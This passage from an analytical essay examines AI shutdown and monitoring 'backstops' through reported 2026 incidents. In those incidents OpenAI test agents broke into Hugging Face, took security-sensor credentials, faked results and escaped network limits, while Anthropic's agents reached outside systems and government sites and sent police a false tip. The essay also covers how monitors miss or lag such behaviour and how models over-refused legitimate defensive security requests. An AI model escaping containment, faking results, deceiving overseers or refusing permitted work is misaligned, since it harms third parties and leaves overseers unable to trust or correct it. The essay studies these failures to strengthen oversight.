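METR did not test the claim. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the company's planned fixes, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The claim is therefore OpenAI's own estimate of how a later system would have handled an incident the company had already studied in detail.

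METR's experience also shows how hard such records are to read. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. They had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors they did not catch for some time, and its search for tampering missed cases they later found by other means. The work took six days on site and about $400,000 of computing credits. A live monitor looks for less, but it has to cover far more records and judge them much sooner.

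The two reports also appear to differ on whether agents could alter the evidence. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. METR found faked results in at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%. All were small experiments, and the steps that set them up remained visible, so a careful monitor could still have noticed. The reports may describe different logs, but people designing monitors cannot assume that the record of an agent's actions is always accurate.

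Küsters objects more broadly that recognising bad behaviour in one record after the event is different from raising useful alerts while agents produce millions of records. If the base rate is low, meaning that only a tiny share of records contains real danger, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms.

The table below assumes a monitor that catches 90% of dangerous records and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The second and third rows assume 30,000 agents, because METR says only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands. The first row is invented for comparison.

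| Records monitored | Dangerous records | Genuine alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 from all of a developer's work | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 30,000 from the July test, hours after the message board opened | 50 | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| 30,000 from the July test, by 13 July | 1,200 | 1,080 | 29 | 97% |

In the first row, staff who spent half an hour on each alert would need about 545 hours to clear them. But in the July test, the bad behaviour was so common that alerts from one evaluation would soon have stood out. This makes OpenAI's claim more believable for the attack it describes, but it is much weaker evidence about a single agent doing something dangerous among a million harmless ones. OpenAI has not published the false-alarm rate needed to settle the question.

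Küsters wrote after OpenAI's conference talk on 5 August but before its full report, and he believed that the agents' behaviour came to light only through the July outage. The full report revealed earlier sightings in May and June. But he was right that the useful warnings came from ordinary security monitoring, not from the agents' reasoning. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all arose from activity on the network or in the company's systems. This is a good reason to keep that kind of detection alongside chain-of-thought monitoring.

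Even a page that worked perfectly would only have alerted the responders. On 27 June the responders received an alert, found its cause and let the run continue.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new procedure is aimed at that decision. Its monitors check for signs such as deception, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a detection. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour and start the 30-minute limit described earlier, after which OpenAI expects a pause unless the alert has proved false.

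The new rule reverses the burden of proof. In June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The new rule would probably have required a pause on 27 June, since the responders had confirmed that the alert was about real activity. But responders still have to judge whether an alert is false, and a tired one might call it false because the behaviour came from a test, which is roughly how the June alert came to seem acceptable.

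The two periods can add up to an hour. On 11 July, the agents were sharing live credentials with one another 26 minutes after the first leak of Hugging Face's internal data. An alert raised at the breach would have been too late, though one raised on 8 July, when agents regained internet access, would have left about three days. The rule therefore depends on monitors detecting preparations for an attack.

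The rule would have helped with the attack on OpenAI's own systems. If responders had paused the tests half an hour after the 19 July alert, the pause would have come more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. This assumes responders would have treated the alert as severe, but its severity was far from obvious at the time.

In August, OpenAI was still building the parts that would depend less on people. One would end a test automatically if the paged staff didn't respond within a short time. Another would let responders halt every run of a certain type across the company, to protect against the kind of incomplete shutdown seen in July. Fully automatic shutdown for severe problems remained a goal.

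### Late monitoring and powers without a named holder

Both of OpenAI's main problems, slow intervention and unclear authority, had appeared in an academic analysis the month before the attack. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used three methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to study coding agents at work inside a typical AI developer. The group, which included researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a research organisation that works on managing AI risk, used public documents from several developers.

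In one of their scenarios, a shutdown command arrives after the system has already done harm. This can happen without any technical failure, for example if a warning waits in a queue or a company's decision procedure takes too long.

The paper also found that Anthropic and OpenAI said they monitored coding agents after a session ended. A reviewer might therefore approve an agent's code before the monitor had assessed the session. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, OpenAI monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with the review arriving about 30 minutes later. High coverage does little to prevent damage if an agent can cause it in the first ten minutes of a four-hour session.

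METR identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the July attack started, and more than 90% of them quickly joined it. A monitor that reviewed the agents' sessions only after they ended would have been too late to stop them.

Carlucci and colleagues also found a named role with the power to expand a model's deployment before an audit was complete, but none with the power to reduce it. Nor could they tell from the published documents who could pause or restrict a model. A company may well have assigned these powers internally, but outsiders cannot check whether a backstop is credible without knowing who is supposed to use it.

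OpenAI partly conceded this point in its August plan, promising to clarify who decides whether to pause an activity, isolate a system, or approve its return to service. Including the return to service matters, given what happened after 7 July.

Carlucci and colleagues also describe how safeguards can weaken without a single obvious failure. Staff grant exceptions to speed up work, remove monitoring rules that never seem to find anything, and keep the same number of reviewers as agents write more code. Each change may be reasonable, but together they reduce protection. Replacing a model can also weaken protection overnight, because the monitor's settings still reflect the previous model's behaviour. The researchers lacked the internal data to show how often this happens. They suggest that developers regularly give auditors figures such as the time from alert to intervention, which was 22 days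 for OpenAI's June alert.

### OpenAI stops again in September

The new approach was soon called on again. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also announced a pause on all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and on their use with tools.

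News organisations gave different reasons for the wider pause. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). Both reasons may have contributed, since OpenAI was disclosing the summer incidents at about the same time.

OpenAI responded far faster than in June. It began a company-wide pause within five days of the incident, whereas the first shutdown of ExploitGym came 22 days after the June alert. It also made a large sacrifice by pausing training, which it needs to produce its next model. This is the best evidence so far that OpenAI will use its backstop when doing so sets back its own work. But the company was under intense public scrutiny after the July attack, and a quieter period would be a harder test.

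The incident also shows that a backstop was still needed after containment had been strengthened. OpenAI had spent the summer tightening its network controls, yet an agent found a way out.

OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. No report of a restart had appeared by early October 2026. OpenAI sets this condition and decides when the condition is met, just as it decided to resume testing on 7 July.

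### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic had the opposite problem. It acted quickly once it found its incidents, but it took months to find them.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, when it found signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three cases in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. It notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so their safeguards had given no warning either.

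The company later reported that it had also halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside partners and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These pauses came after the incidents, so they could only prevent further ones.

The first search was incomplete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the agents missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

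Anthropic next ran a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewer was from the same model family as the models it was checking and may share their blind spots.

All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner. A configuration error had connected the tests to the open internet, although the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic had also switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, as OpenAI had. Both companies counted on isolation, but these tests were not isolated, and nothing alerted Anthropic to the problem.

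Outside attention helped even before METR published any findings on the incidents, because preparing the transcripts exposed a gap in Anthropic's search. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of AI agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with the ability to run the models involved. In its work on the Hugging Face attack, it could not run the research model mainly responsible.

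Searches of this kind require records. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new Anthropic system for business customers that combines automatic monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. This protects customers' privacy, but it makes the live monitor more important, since nobody can go back months later and look for what it missed.

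Anthropic's review continued to find problems into the autumn. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes attempts by Anthropic's agents to get into or interfere with federal, state and local government sites. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while performing example tasks on random web pages. The tip was dated 18 July, and the police said in October that Anthropic had only recently told them about it.

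Anthropic has since dropped some of the evaluations that used public websites and moved others offline. It has also restricted what its models can do with some internet tools, and built software to detect and block this kind of behaviour. In the Philadelphia case, the police department's system had already marked the tip as spam.

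## Can a backstop make the whole system less safe?

In the incidents of 2026, backstops did too little or acted too late. A backstop can also add to the danger it is meant to reduce. People may take more risks because they feel protected, or leave the work to whoever runs the other layer. The backstop may also cause an accident itself, or use money that would have gone to the primary safeguard.

### Taking more risks because of the protection

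Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. Risk compensation is broader, and means that people respond to any safety measure by being less careful, even if they would bear the loss themselves.

Either effect can cancel the benefit of a backstop. Suppose a backstop stops half of the failures that reach it. If the developer relies on it and lets the primary safeguard fail twice as often, just as much harm gets through as before. In general, if primary failures become r times as frequent after the backstop arrives, and c is the backstop's conditional failure probability, then:

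Harm with the backstop / harm without it = r × c

The system becomes less safe if r is greater than 1/c.

| Conditional failure probability (c) | Increase in primary failures that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times |
| 0.35 | 2.9 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 1.1 times |

The more reliable a backstop is, the more careless people can become before it stops reducing harm overall. But how careless they become depends on how reliable they think it is. The shutdown in the earlier example failed in 1% of drills and about half the times it was really needed. If its developer trusted the drills and let primary failures triple, the developer would expect 97% less harm than with no backstop, but there would actually be about 50% more.

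Banking provides some of the best evidence of moral hazard. Under deposit insurance, a government or a fund promises to repay depositors if their bank fails. This can prevent a panic in which everyone withdraws money at once, but it also gives depositors less reason to avoid reckless banks. *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2002) compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where governments had deregulated interest rates and institutions were weak. More generous coverage made the effect stronger.

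Countries with fragile banks may be more likely to adopt insurance, so this kind of comparison cannot fully establish the cause. A later study by Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu, *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (2014), found that generous insurance went with riskier banks in the years before the global financial crisis and with safer ones during it. Over the whole period, the harm outweighed the benefit.

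Seat belts give a very different result. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers who felt safer would drive less carefully and endanger other people. Cohen and Einav tested this in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), using data from every US state for 1983 to 1997. A driver's belt doesn't protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so if belts made drivers careless, deaths in those groups should have risen with belt use. They found no statistically significant effect. They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year.

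Some earlier studies had found that seat belts encouraged careless driving. Cohen and Einav reproduced some of those findings, then showed that the effect was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for people's tendency to buckle up when the roads are dangerous. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019, and its main estimates also showed little sign of riskier driving. However, three of the four estimates that gave more weight to populous states linked stricter enforcement to more deaths among people outside the car, so a modest effect remains possible.

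Only a large effect would cancel the benefit. Laboratory evidence cited by Cohen and Einav suggests that seat belts prevent 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents. For belt wearers to be no better off, serious accidents would have to become about 1.7 to 2 times as common.

Banks and drivers may differ because a bank can earn much more from risky loans, while a driver gains a few minutes by speeding. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a 2000 review by Hedlund, which concluded that risk compensation occurs in some settings but not others, depending on whether people can see the safety measure, how much they think it helps, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have.

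AI developers look more like banks. Their engineers know about the shutdown, expect it to work, and decide how carefully to test everything else. Competition gives developers a motive to hurry, and much of the loss from an accident would fall on others, as it did on Hugging Face. There is little direct evidence that a backstop makes developers less careful. In July, OpenAI relied on containment while other safeguards were off, but it had turned them off to measure what its models could do, so the case doesn't show that containment made it careless.

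Developers may also take risks for reasons unrelated to feeling safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory game in which pairs of players raced to develop AI. Players often chose the unsafe option, which was faster and paid better, even when the maximum private risk was 0.9. Players who were behind chose it more often. If people take such risks even when they could lose heavily themselves, removing a backstop would probably do little to make them careful.

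### A backstop that makes a risky release worthwhile

A backstop can increase risk even if the developer correctly judges how much protection it adds. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" between a system too unsafe for its developer to release and one safe enough to benefit society. Releasing a system in this valley benefits the developer but harms everyone else overall. The paper is about alignment work, but a backstop could also move a system into the valley by making it safe enough for the developer to release.

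Suppose a release would earn the developer $1 billion and bring society, including the developer, $3 billion. A catastrophe would cost the developer $10 billion and society $100 billion.

| Chance of catastrophe after release | Developer's expected gain from release | Does it release? | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$1 billion | No | $0 |
| 5% | $0.5 billion | Yes | −$2 billion |
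| 2% | $0.8 billion | Yes | $1 billion |

If a backstop cut the chance of catastrophe after release from 20% to 5%, the developer would release a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, leaving society $2 billion worse off. A backstop that cut the chance to 2% would solve the problem. Guest and colleagues suggest another solution, a licensing system in which a regulator could block releases that carry more risk than society will accept.

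Insurers have a reason to limit moral hazard because they pay the claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a long debate over whether they succeed. Supporters cite insurers that audit their customers, enforce safety codes and pay for research, while critics cite insurers that underprice policies to win business or encourage customers to tick boxes and hide information. An insurer that wanted to limit a developer's reliance on its backstop would at least need to know how often the primary safeguard fails, including when the backstop prevents any harm.

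### Leaving the work to the other layer

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known argument that extra protection can backfire, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He gave three reasons why a site that holds nuclear material could become less secure by hiring more guards.

First, an added safeguard can introduce errors that defeat the whole system. For example, any new guard might be a thief, with access and knowledge that outsiders lack. Suppose outsiders have a 1% chance each year of attempting a theft, and each group of guards independently stops half of all attempts. Each group also has a 0.01% chance each year of containing someone who steals the material. The total yearly risk of theft is 0.51% with one group and falls to about 0.076% with six. A seventh group raises it to 0.078%, and an eighth to 0.084%.

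AI safeguards can create the same kind of opening. A monitor needs access to the systems it watches, and a shutdown mechanism needs authority over every machine, so anyone who takes control of either gains powers that would not otherwise exist. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security sensors.

Sagan's second reason is shirking. People work less carefully if they believe someone else will catch what they miss. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of dangerous changes to a program, so 10% get through. Adding an equally careful reviewer whose misses are independent of the first's would cut that to 1%. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches only 65%, about 12% get through, which is worse than having one careful reviewer.

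The third is overcompensation, Sagan's term for taking greater risks because redundancy makes a system seem safer. One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986 when hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint sealed by two rubber rings. Engineers had seen damage to the first ring on earlier flights but accepted it, partly because they trusted the second.

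Sagan drew on accidents and research into organisations, and did not measure how much less careful guards become. He therefore shows that extra layers can do harm, but not how often they do. In the reviewer example, each reviewer's miss rate would have to more than triple before the pair did worse than one careful reviewer. The people who maintain an automatic limit on network traffic can also become less careful, but the limit itself doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance while it runs.

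A developer could reduce shirking by treating every demand on the backstop as a failure of the primary safeguard, even when the backstop prevents any harm, and making the team behind the primary safeguard explain it. The developer could also detect growing reliance by counting demands. If they rose from ten a year to thirty after the backstop was added, the developer could estimate r in the formula above, after allowing for any increase in use or change of model.

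### When the safeguard causes the accident

A safeguard can cause the kind of accident it is meant to contain, because it adds a part that can break. Fermi 1, a nuclear reactor near Monroe, Michigan, was cooled by liquid sodium. During its design, engineers added zirconium plates at the bottom of the reactor vessel to protect the vessel if fuel melted and fell. In October 1966 a plate came loose, and the flowing sodium carried it to the openings through which coolant reached the fuel, causing some of the fuel to overheat and melt.

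The operators shut the reactor down by hand. Two of its 105 fuel assemblies had melted, but according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, no contamination was recorded outside the containment. Other layers of protection limited the damage, but the reactor didn't run again until 1970. The plate was useful only if fuel melted, so in normal operation it added a hazard and no benefit. Engineers have to check whether a safeguard could cause accidents as carefully as they check whether it would prevent them.

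A working safeguard can also do harm in a more ordinary way, by acting when there was nothing to stop, which is called spurious activation. A false alarm that halts a chatbot for a few minutes is a nuisance, but one that halts an agent partway through changing a hospital's records could leave the records worse than they were before the agent started.

Hugging Face ran into this problem while investigating the July attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and first sent it to leading commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker.

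The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own computers. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company. A victim without such a model and the hardware to run it might have lost time. Primary safeguards had blocked the requests, but an oversensitive backstop would do similar damage.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), published four months earlier, suggests this was not an isolated event. It studied 2,390 legitimate requests that students had made while defending live computer systems in a US competition. The three models tested refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals, and the rate depended heavily on the task.

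| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which the student claimed to have permission, compared with 11.6% of other requests, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. The models dated from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current ones. Refusals also depend on the material being analyzed. The models refused none of the students' log requests (last row), but Hugging Face could not get its logs analyzed because they were full of attack commands.

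The refusals started an argument about whether American developers should relax their safeguards. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, as saying the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told her that defenders need open models they can use without permission. His company's business depends on open models, but the complaint about delay during an attack is fair.

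Even so, Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted users more access, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Such a programme loosens the safeguard for verified users and keeps it in place for everyone else. It works best if defenders enrol before an attack, when there is time to verify them.

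Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several detectors to agree before a shutdown. The table shows results for hypothetical detectors that each miss 10% of real dangers, raise a false alarm on 1% of days, and err independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Real dangers missed | Days with a false shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 1% |
| Two detectors, either can trigger a shutdown | 1% | 2% |
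| Two detectors, both must agree | 19% | 0.01% |
| Three detectors, any two must agree | 2.8% | 0.03% |

The last arrangement improves on a single detector in both respects. The benefit would shrink if the detectors were similar AI models.

People may also disable a shutdown mechanism that often activates needlessly, as the F-16's designers feared pilots would. An AI developer's staff could do this by raising the alert threshold or exempting the projects that trigger the most alerts.

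### Paying for a second layer

A backstop uses money and staff time that could go to the primary safeguard. Critics within AI safety argue that this is often a bad trade-off when the danger comes from an intelligent opponent, because a capable enough opponent may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. Installing more consumer antivirus programs and firewalls, for example, won't stop government hackers who know of a flaw that nobody else has found. On this view, the developer should build one very strong layer instead. More layers also make a system more complex, so its designers are more likely to overlook a mistake or an unexpected interaction.

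Suppose a developer has the resources to build either five weak layers or one strong one. Each weak layer independently stops half of ordinary attacks but never stops an expert attack. The strong layer stops 90% of each kind.

| Defence | Ordinary attacks that succeed | Expert attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Five weak layers | 3% | 100% |
| One strong layer | 10% | 10% |

If every attack does the same damage, the strong layer is better once experts make up more than about 7% of attacks. Experts usually do more damage, so the threshold would be lower in practice. The five weak layers might well be better against misuse by ordinary customers, but a developer worried about a hostile state or a very capable misaligned model should prefer the strong one.

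Safety engineers object that defence in depth calls for a second barrier because even an excellent first one can fail. It was never meant as a choice between many poor barriers and one good one, and they don't accept a second barrier as an excuse for a weak first one. The critics can answer that budgets are limited, so someone still has to choose which barrier to spend more on.

Because the formula for harm multiplies the two failure probabilities, the next dollar should go to whichever safeguard's failure probability it would cut by the larger percentage. If $1 million would either cut the primary safeguard's failures from 1% to 0.9% or pay for a first backstop that stops half of them, the backstop is the better purchase. Once the backstop works 90% of the time it is needed, improving it further may cost far more, and the same money might do more good in the primary safeguard. The developer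 has to estimate these percentages for the attackers it is most worried about, since a backstop that stops half of ordinary attacks may stop none by experts.

The critics' case is also weaker against a backstop that is strong and simple, such as a network limit that an expert can't talk or trick their way past. If a developer is unsure how strong its main safeguard is, such a limit also protects against the possibility that it has overestimated that safeguard.

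### Postponing failure until systems are more powerful

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more radical argument in *AI Safety*, that safeguards can be harmful even when they work as intended and require no trade-offs. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before falling, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now instead of dying later.

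Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure will certainly occur. They suggest defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
- We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safeguards than if we don't.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

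If all four premises are true, we shouldn't provide the safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't extend the argument to all safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not lead to more dangerous instruments.

A backstop could increase the expected damage from the first harmful failure by delaying it. Suppose the damage a failure would do grows by 20% a year, and the primary safeguard has a 50% chance of failing in any year. Without a backstop, the expected damage from the first failure is 1.5 times what a failure would do today. Now add a backstop that prevents half of the failures from causing harm but changes nothing else. The yearly chance of harm drops to 25%, so the first harmful failure tends to come later, and its expected damage doubles to 3 times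 today's level.

This backstop is silent, because nobody learns anything when it acts. A real shutdown can tell its developer that the primary safeguard has failed, before any serious harm, and so give the developer time to correct the fault. Let w be the chance that the developer responds to such a warning with a lasting correction that prevents any later failure. The expected damage is then:

0.25 × 1.2 / (1 − 1.2 × (0.75 − 0.25w))

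| Chance that a warning leads to a lasting correction (w) | Chance that a harmful failure ever occurs | Expected damage, relative to a failure today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3 |
| One in three | 75% | 1.5 |
| One in two | 67% | 1.2 |
| Certain | 50% | 0.75 |

In this example, the backstop does more good than harm if at least one warning in three leads to a lasting correction. After such a correction, the first premise no longer holds, because a harmful failure may never occur. The third premise is also doubtful if the developer pauses after a warning, because its systems stop growing more powerful during the pause.

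Cappelen and colleagues argue against such hopes. Lessons have to be applied by fallible people and organisations, who may not keep up with advances in AI. Near-perfect safety also requires great precision, while a powerful system can do damage almost at random. They argue that if capabilities keep growing, even a small remaining chance of failure will eventually lead to a large disaster. This objection applies to the calculation above, which treats a correction as permanent even though a new model may fail in a way the old one did not.

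OpenAI's record in 2026 gives some support to both sides. None of the warnings between May and early July led to a lasting correction, and a backstop used that way is close to the silent one in the example. But in September, OpenAI paused training after a single agent escaped, which is the kind of response that makes a warning valuable.

A safeguard that hides failures from people outside the developer raises a similar problem. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose strange and hostile replies in early 2023 did little harm but made many people aware of the problem of alignment. They suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not suppress this behaviour with the techniques then available, which might not have worked on more capable systems. A developer can preserve such lessons by publishing the failures its backstop catches. Guest and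 colleagues also advise developers to keep the ability to change or withdraw a system after release, for example by running it on their own computers instead of releasing the weights.

Cappelen and colleagues allow for a safeguard of this kind. If the climber had handles fixed to the rock, she could hold them while climbing and grab them to slow a fall. She might fall from higher up and still be hurt less, so they accept that climbing with handles could be a great idea. A backstop can serve the same purpose for an AI developer if it limits the damage at any level of capability and its warnings lead the developer to stop and make repairs before building something more powerful.

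## Does a backstop have to be independent of the party it backs up?

OpenAI and Anthropic each controlled the primary safeguards on their models and could also stop those models when the safeguards failed. Someone outside the company could have the power to stop the models instead, but would know less and usually act later. Whether an outside backstop is worth those disadvantages depends on why the primary safeguard failed.

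### Able to stop and willing to stop

A credible backstop must be able to work, and its holder must be willing to use it despite the drawbacks. Either condition can fail without the other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, touches on the second in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

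The two conditions multiply:

P(backstop works) = P(it can work) × P(holder uses it | it can work)

Suppose a shutdown mechanism would work in 95% of the cases where it is needed, but the party that controls it would use it in only 40% of those cases. It would then stop 38% of the failures that reach it. Perfecting the mechanism would raise that to 40%, while getting the controlling party to act in 80% of cases would raise it to 76%.

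Drills test only whether the backstop can work, not whether a developer is willing to use it, because stopping an idle system disrupts almost nothing. Evidence of willingness has to come from occasions when stopping set the developer back. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is therefore stronger evidence of its willingness than a long run of successful drills would be.

### Four kinds of dependence

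The holder of a backstop can depend on the party it checks for four things:

- **Working parts:** the backstop runs on the checked party's computers, software or staff. This is the technical dependence that lets one cause disable two safeguards.
- **Information:** the holder learns of trouble only from the checked party, or from records that party controls.
- **Money:** the checked party pays the holder, or can take its business elsewhere.
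- **Permission to act:** the holder needs the checked party's consent to investigate or to stop anything.

If a backstop depends on the party it backs up for working parts, that mostly affects whether the backstop can work, while depending on that party for money or permission mostly affects whether the backstop's holder will use it. Depending on that party for information affects both, since nobody can decide to stop something they haven't heard about.

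Whoever holds a backstop can be free of one kind of dependence and still have another. A tax-funded agency doesn't rely on a company for money, but it may know only what the company chooses to report. METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, has its own staff and publishes critical findings. But Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that METR gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and computing credits from the developers it works with. Developers often deny full access to testers who have no such relationship. A developer could therefore make METR's work much harder, though this doesn't show that METR's findings are biased.

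### The argument for an outside holder

The case for independence rests on two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some failures of primary safeguards come from the developer's own judgement or incentives.
2. A backstop in the developer's hands is subject to the same judgement and incentives.
3. The backstop therefore tends to fail in those same cases.

This is a common-cause failure in which the shared cause is a decision-maker rather than a physical event such as a flood. OpenAI's cybersecurity test fits this pattern. The company judged that it could safely run the test with several safeguards off, and on 27 June its staff judged that the test did not need to stop. Nothing published shows that commercial pressure influenced either decision, so the case supports the argument about judgement better than the one about incentives.

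Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the AI industry police itself while a handful of companies race for customers and investors' money. He adds that Anthropic was winning that race while its chief executive called for a slowdown. Karpf is willing to grant that his concern is genuine, but a sincere chief executive still has to answer to investors.

The second premise describes a tendency that a developer can weaken. A security team that earns its reputation by catching problems has different incentives from a team trying to release a model. But both teams report to the same leaders, who can overrule the security team when a stop would be expensive.

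Many failures are unrelated to the developer's judgement or incentives. If an agent escapes through an unknown software fault, the developer has good reason to stop it and can usually do so faster than an outside body. In July, agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours, so an outside body that needed a day to gather evidence and issue an order would have been too late.

An illustrative calculation shows how much the cause of a demand matters. Suppose an in-house backstop fails in 80% of the demands that arise from the developer's judgement or incentives and in 10% of the others. Suppose also that an outside backstop fails in 40% of both kinds because its holder knows less and acts later. The last column assumes that the two backstops fail independently within each kind of demand.

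| Share of demands caused by the developer's judgement or incentives | In-house backstop fails | Outside backstop fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 40% | 10% |
| 50% | 45% | 40% | 18% |
| 80% | 66% | 40% | 26% |

If a developer could have only one backstop, the in-house one would be better as long as judgement and incentives caused fewer than about 43% of the demands. Having both is much better than having either alone, but this advantage depends on the outsider having its own information. If the outsider heard only what the developer reported, and so failed whenever the developer's judgement did, then in the middle row both backstops would fail in 42% of demands instead of 18%.

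### Why a promise to stop can lose its force

A developer could try to solve the incentive problem by promising in advance to stop. In their 1977 paper *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why such promises often fail. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce today but not the best one to follow when the time comes.

In one of their examples, a government wants to discourage people from building on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. People build there anyway because they expect that once the houses exist, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. The government then pays for the defences.

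A promise to pause AI development can fail in the same way. Suppose a believable promise would earn a developer $3 billion through easier recruitment, loyal customers and lighter regulation, and there is a 40% chance that its models will one day become dangerous enough to require the pause. Pausing would then cost the developer $5 billion but save it an expected $2 billion in its own losses from an accident, for a net cost of $3 billion.

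Suppose a developer gains $3 billion by promising to pause if a danger arises. The danger has a 40% chance of arising, and pausing would then cost the developer a net $3 billion. Beforehand, making the promise and keeping it has an expected value of $3 billion − 0.4 × $3 billion = $1.8 billion. Once the danger has arisen, the developer already has the benefits of the promise. If breaking it would cost only $1 billion in lost trust, a developer that counts only its own gains and losses will break it, whatever the harm to everyone else.

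People who foresee this won't believe the promise, so the developer never earns the $3 billion. It could therefore gain by giving someone else the power to enforce the pause. Kydland and Prescott suggested a related remedy for governments, making rules slow and difficult to change except in an emergency. Their example was economic rules that take effect only two years after a legislature passes them.

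### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out the safeguards that each level of capability would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, in which the company said it would have to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

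Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that pledge. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards, so the change mainly affects future models. The company now commits to delaying development in two situations:

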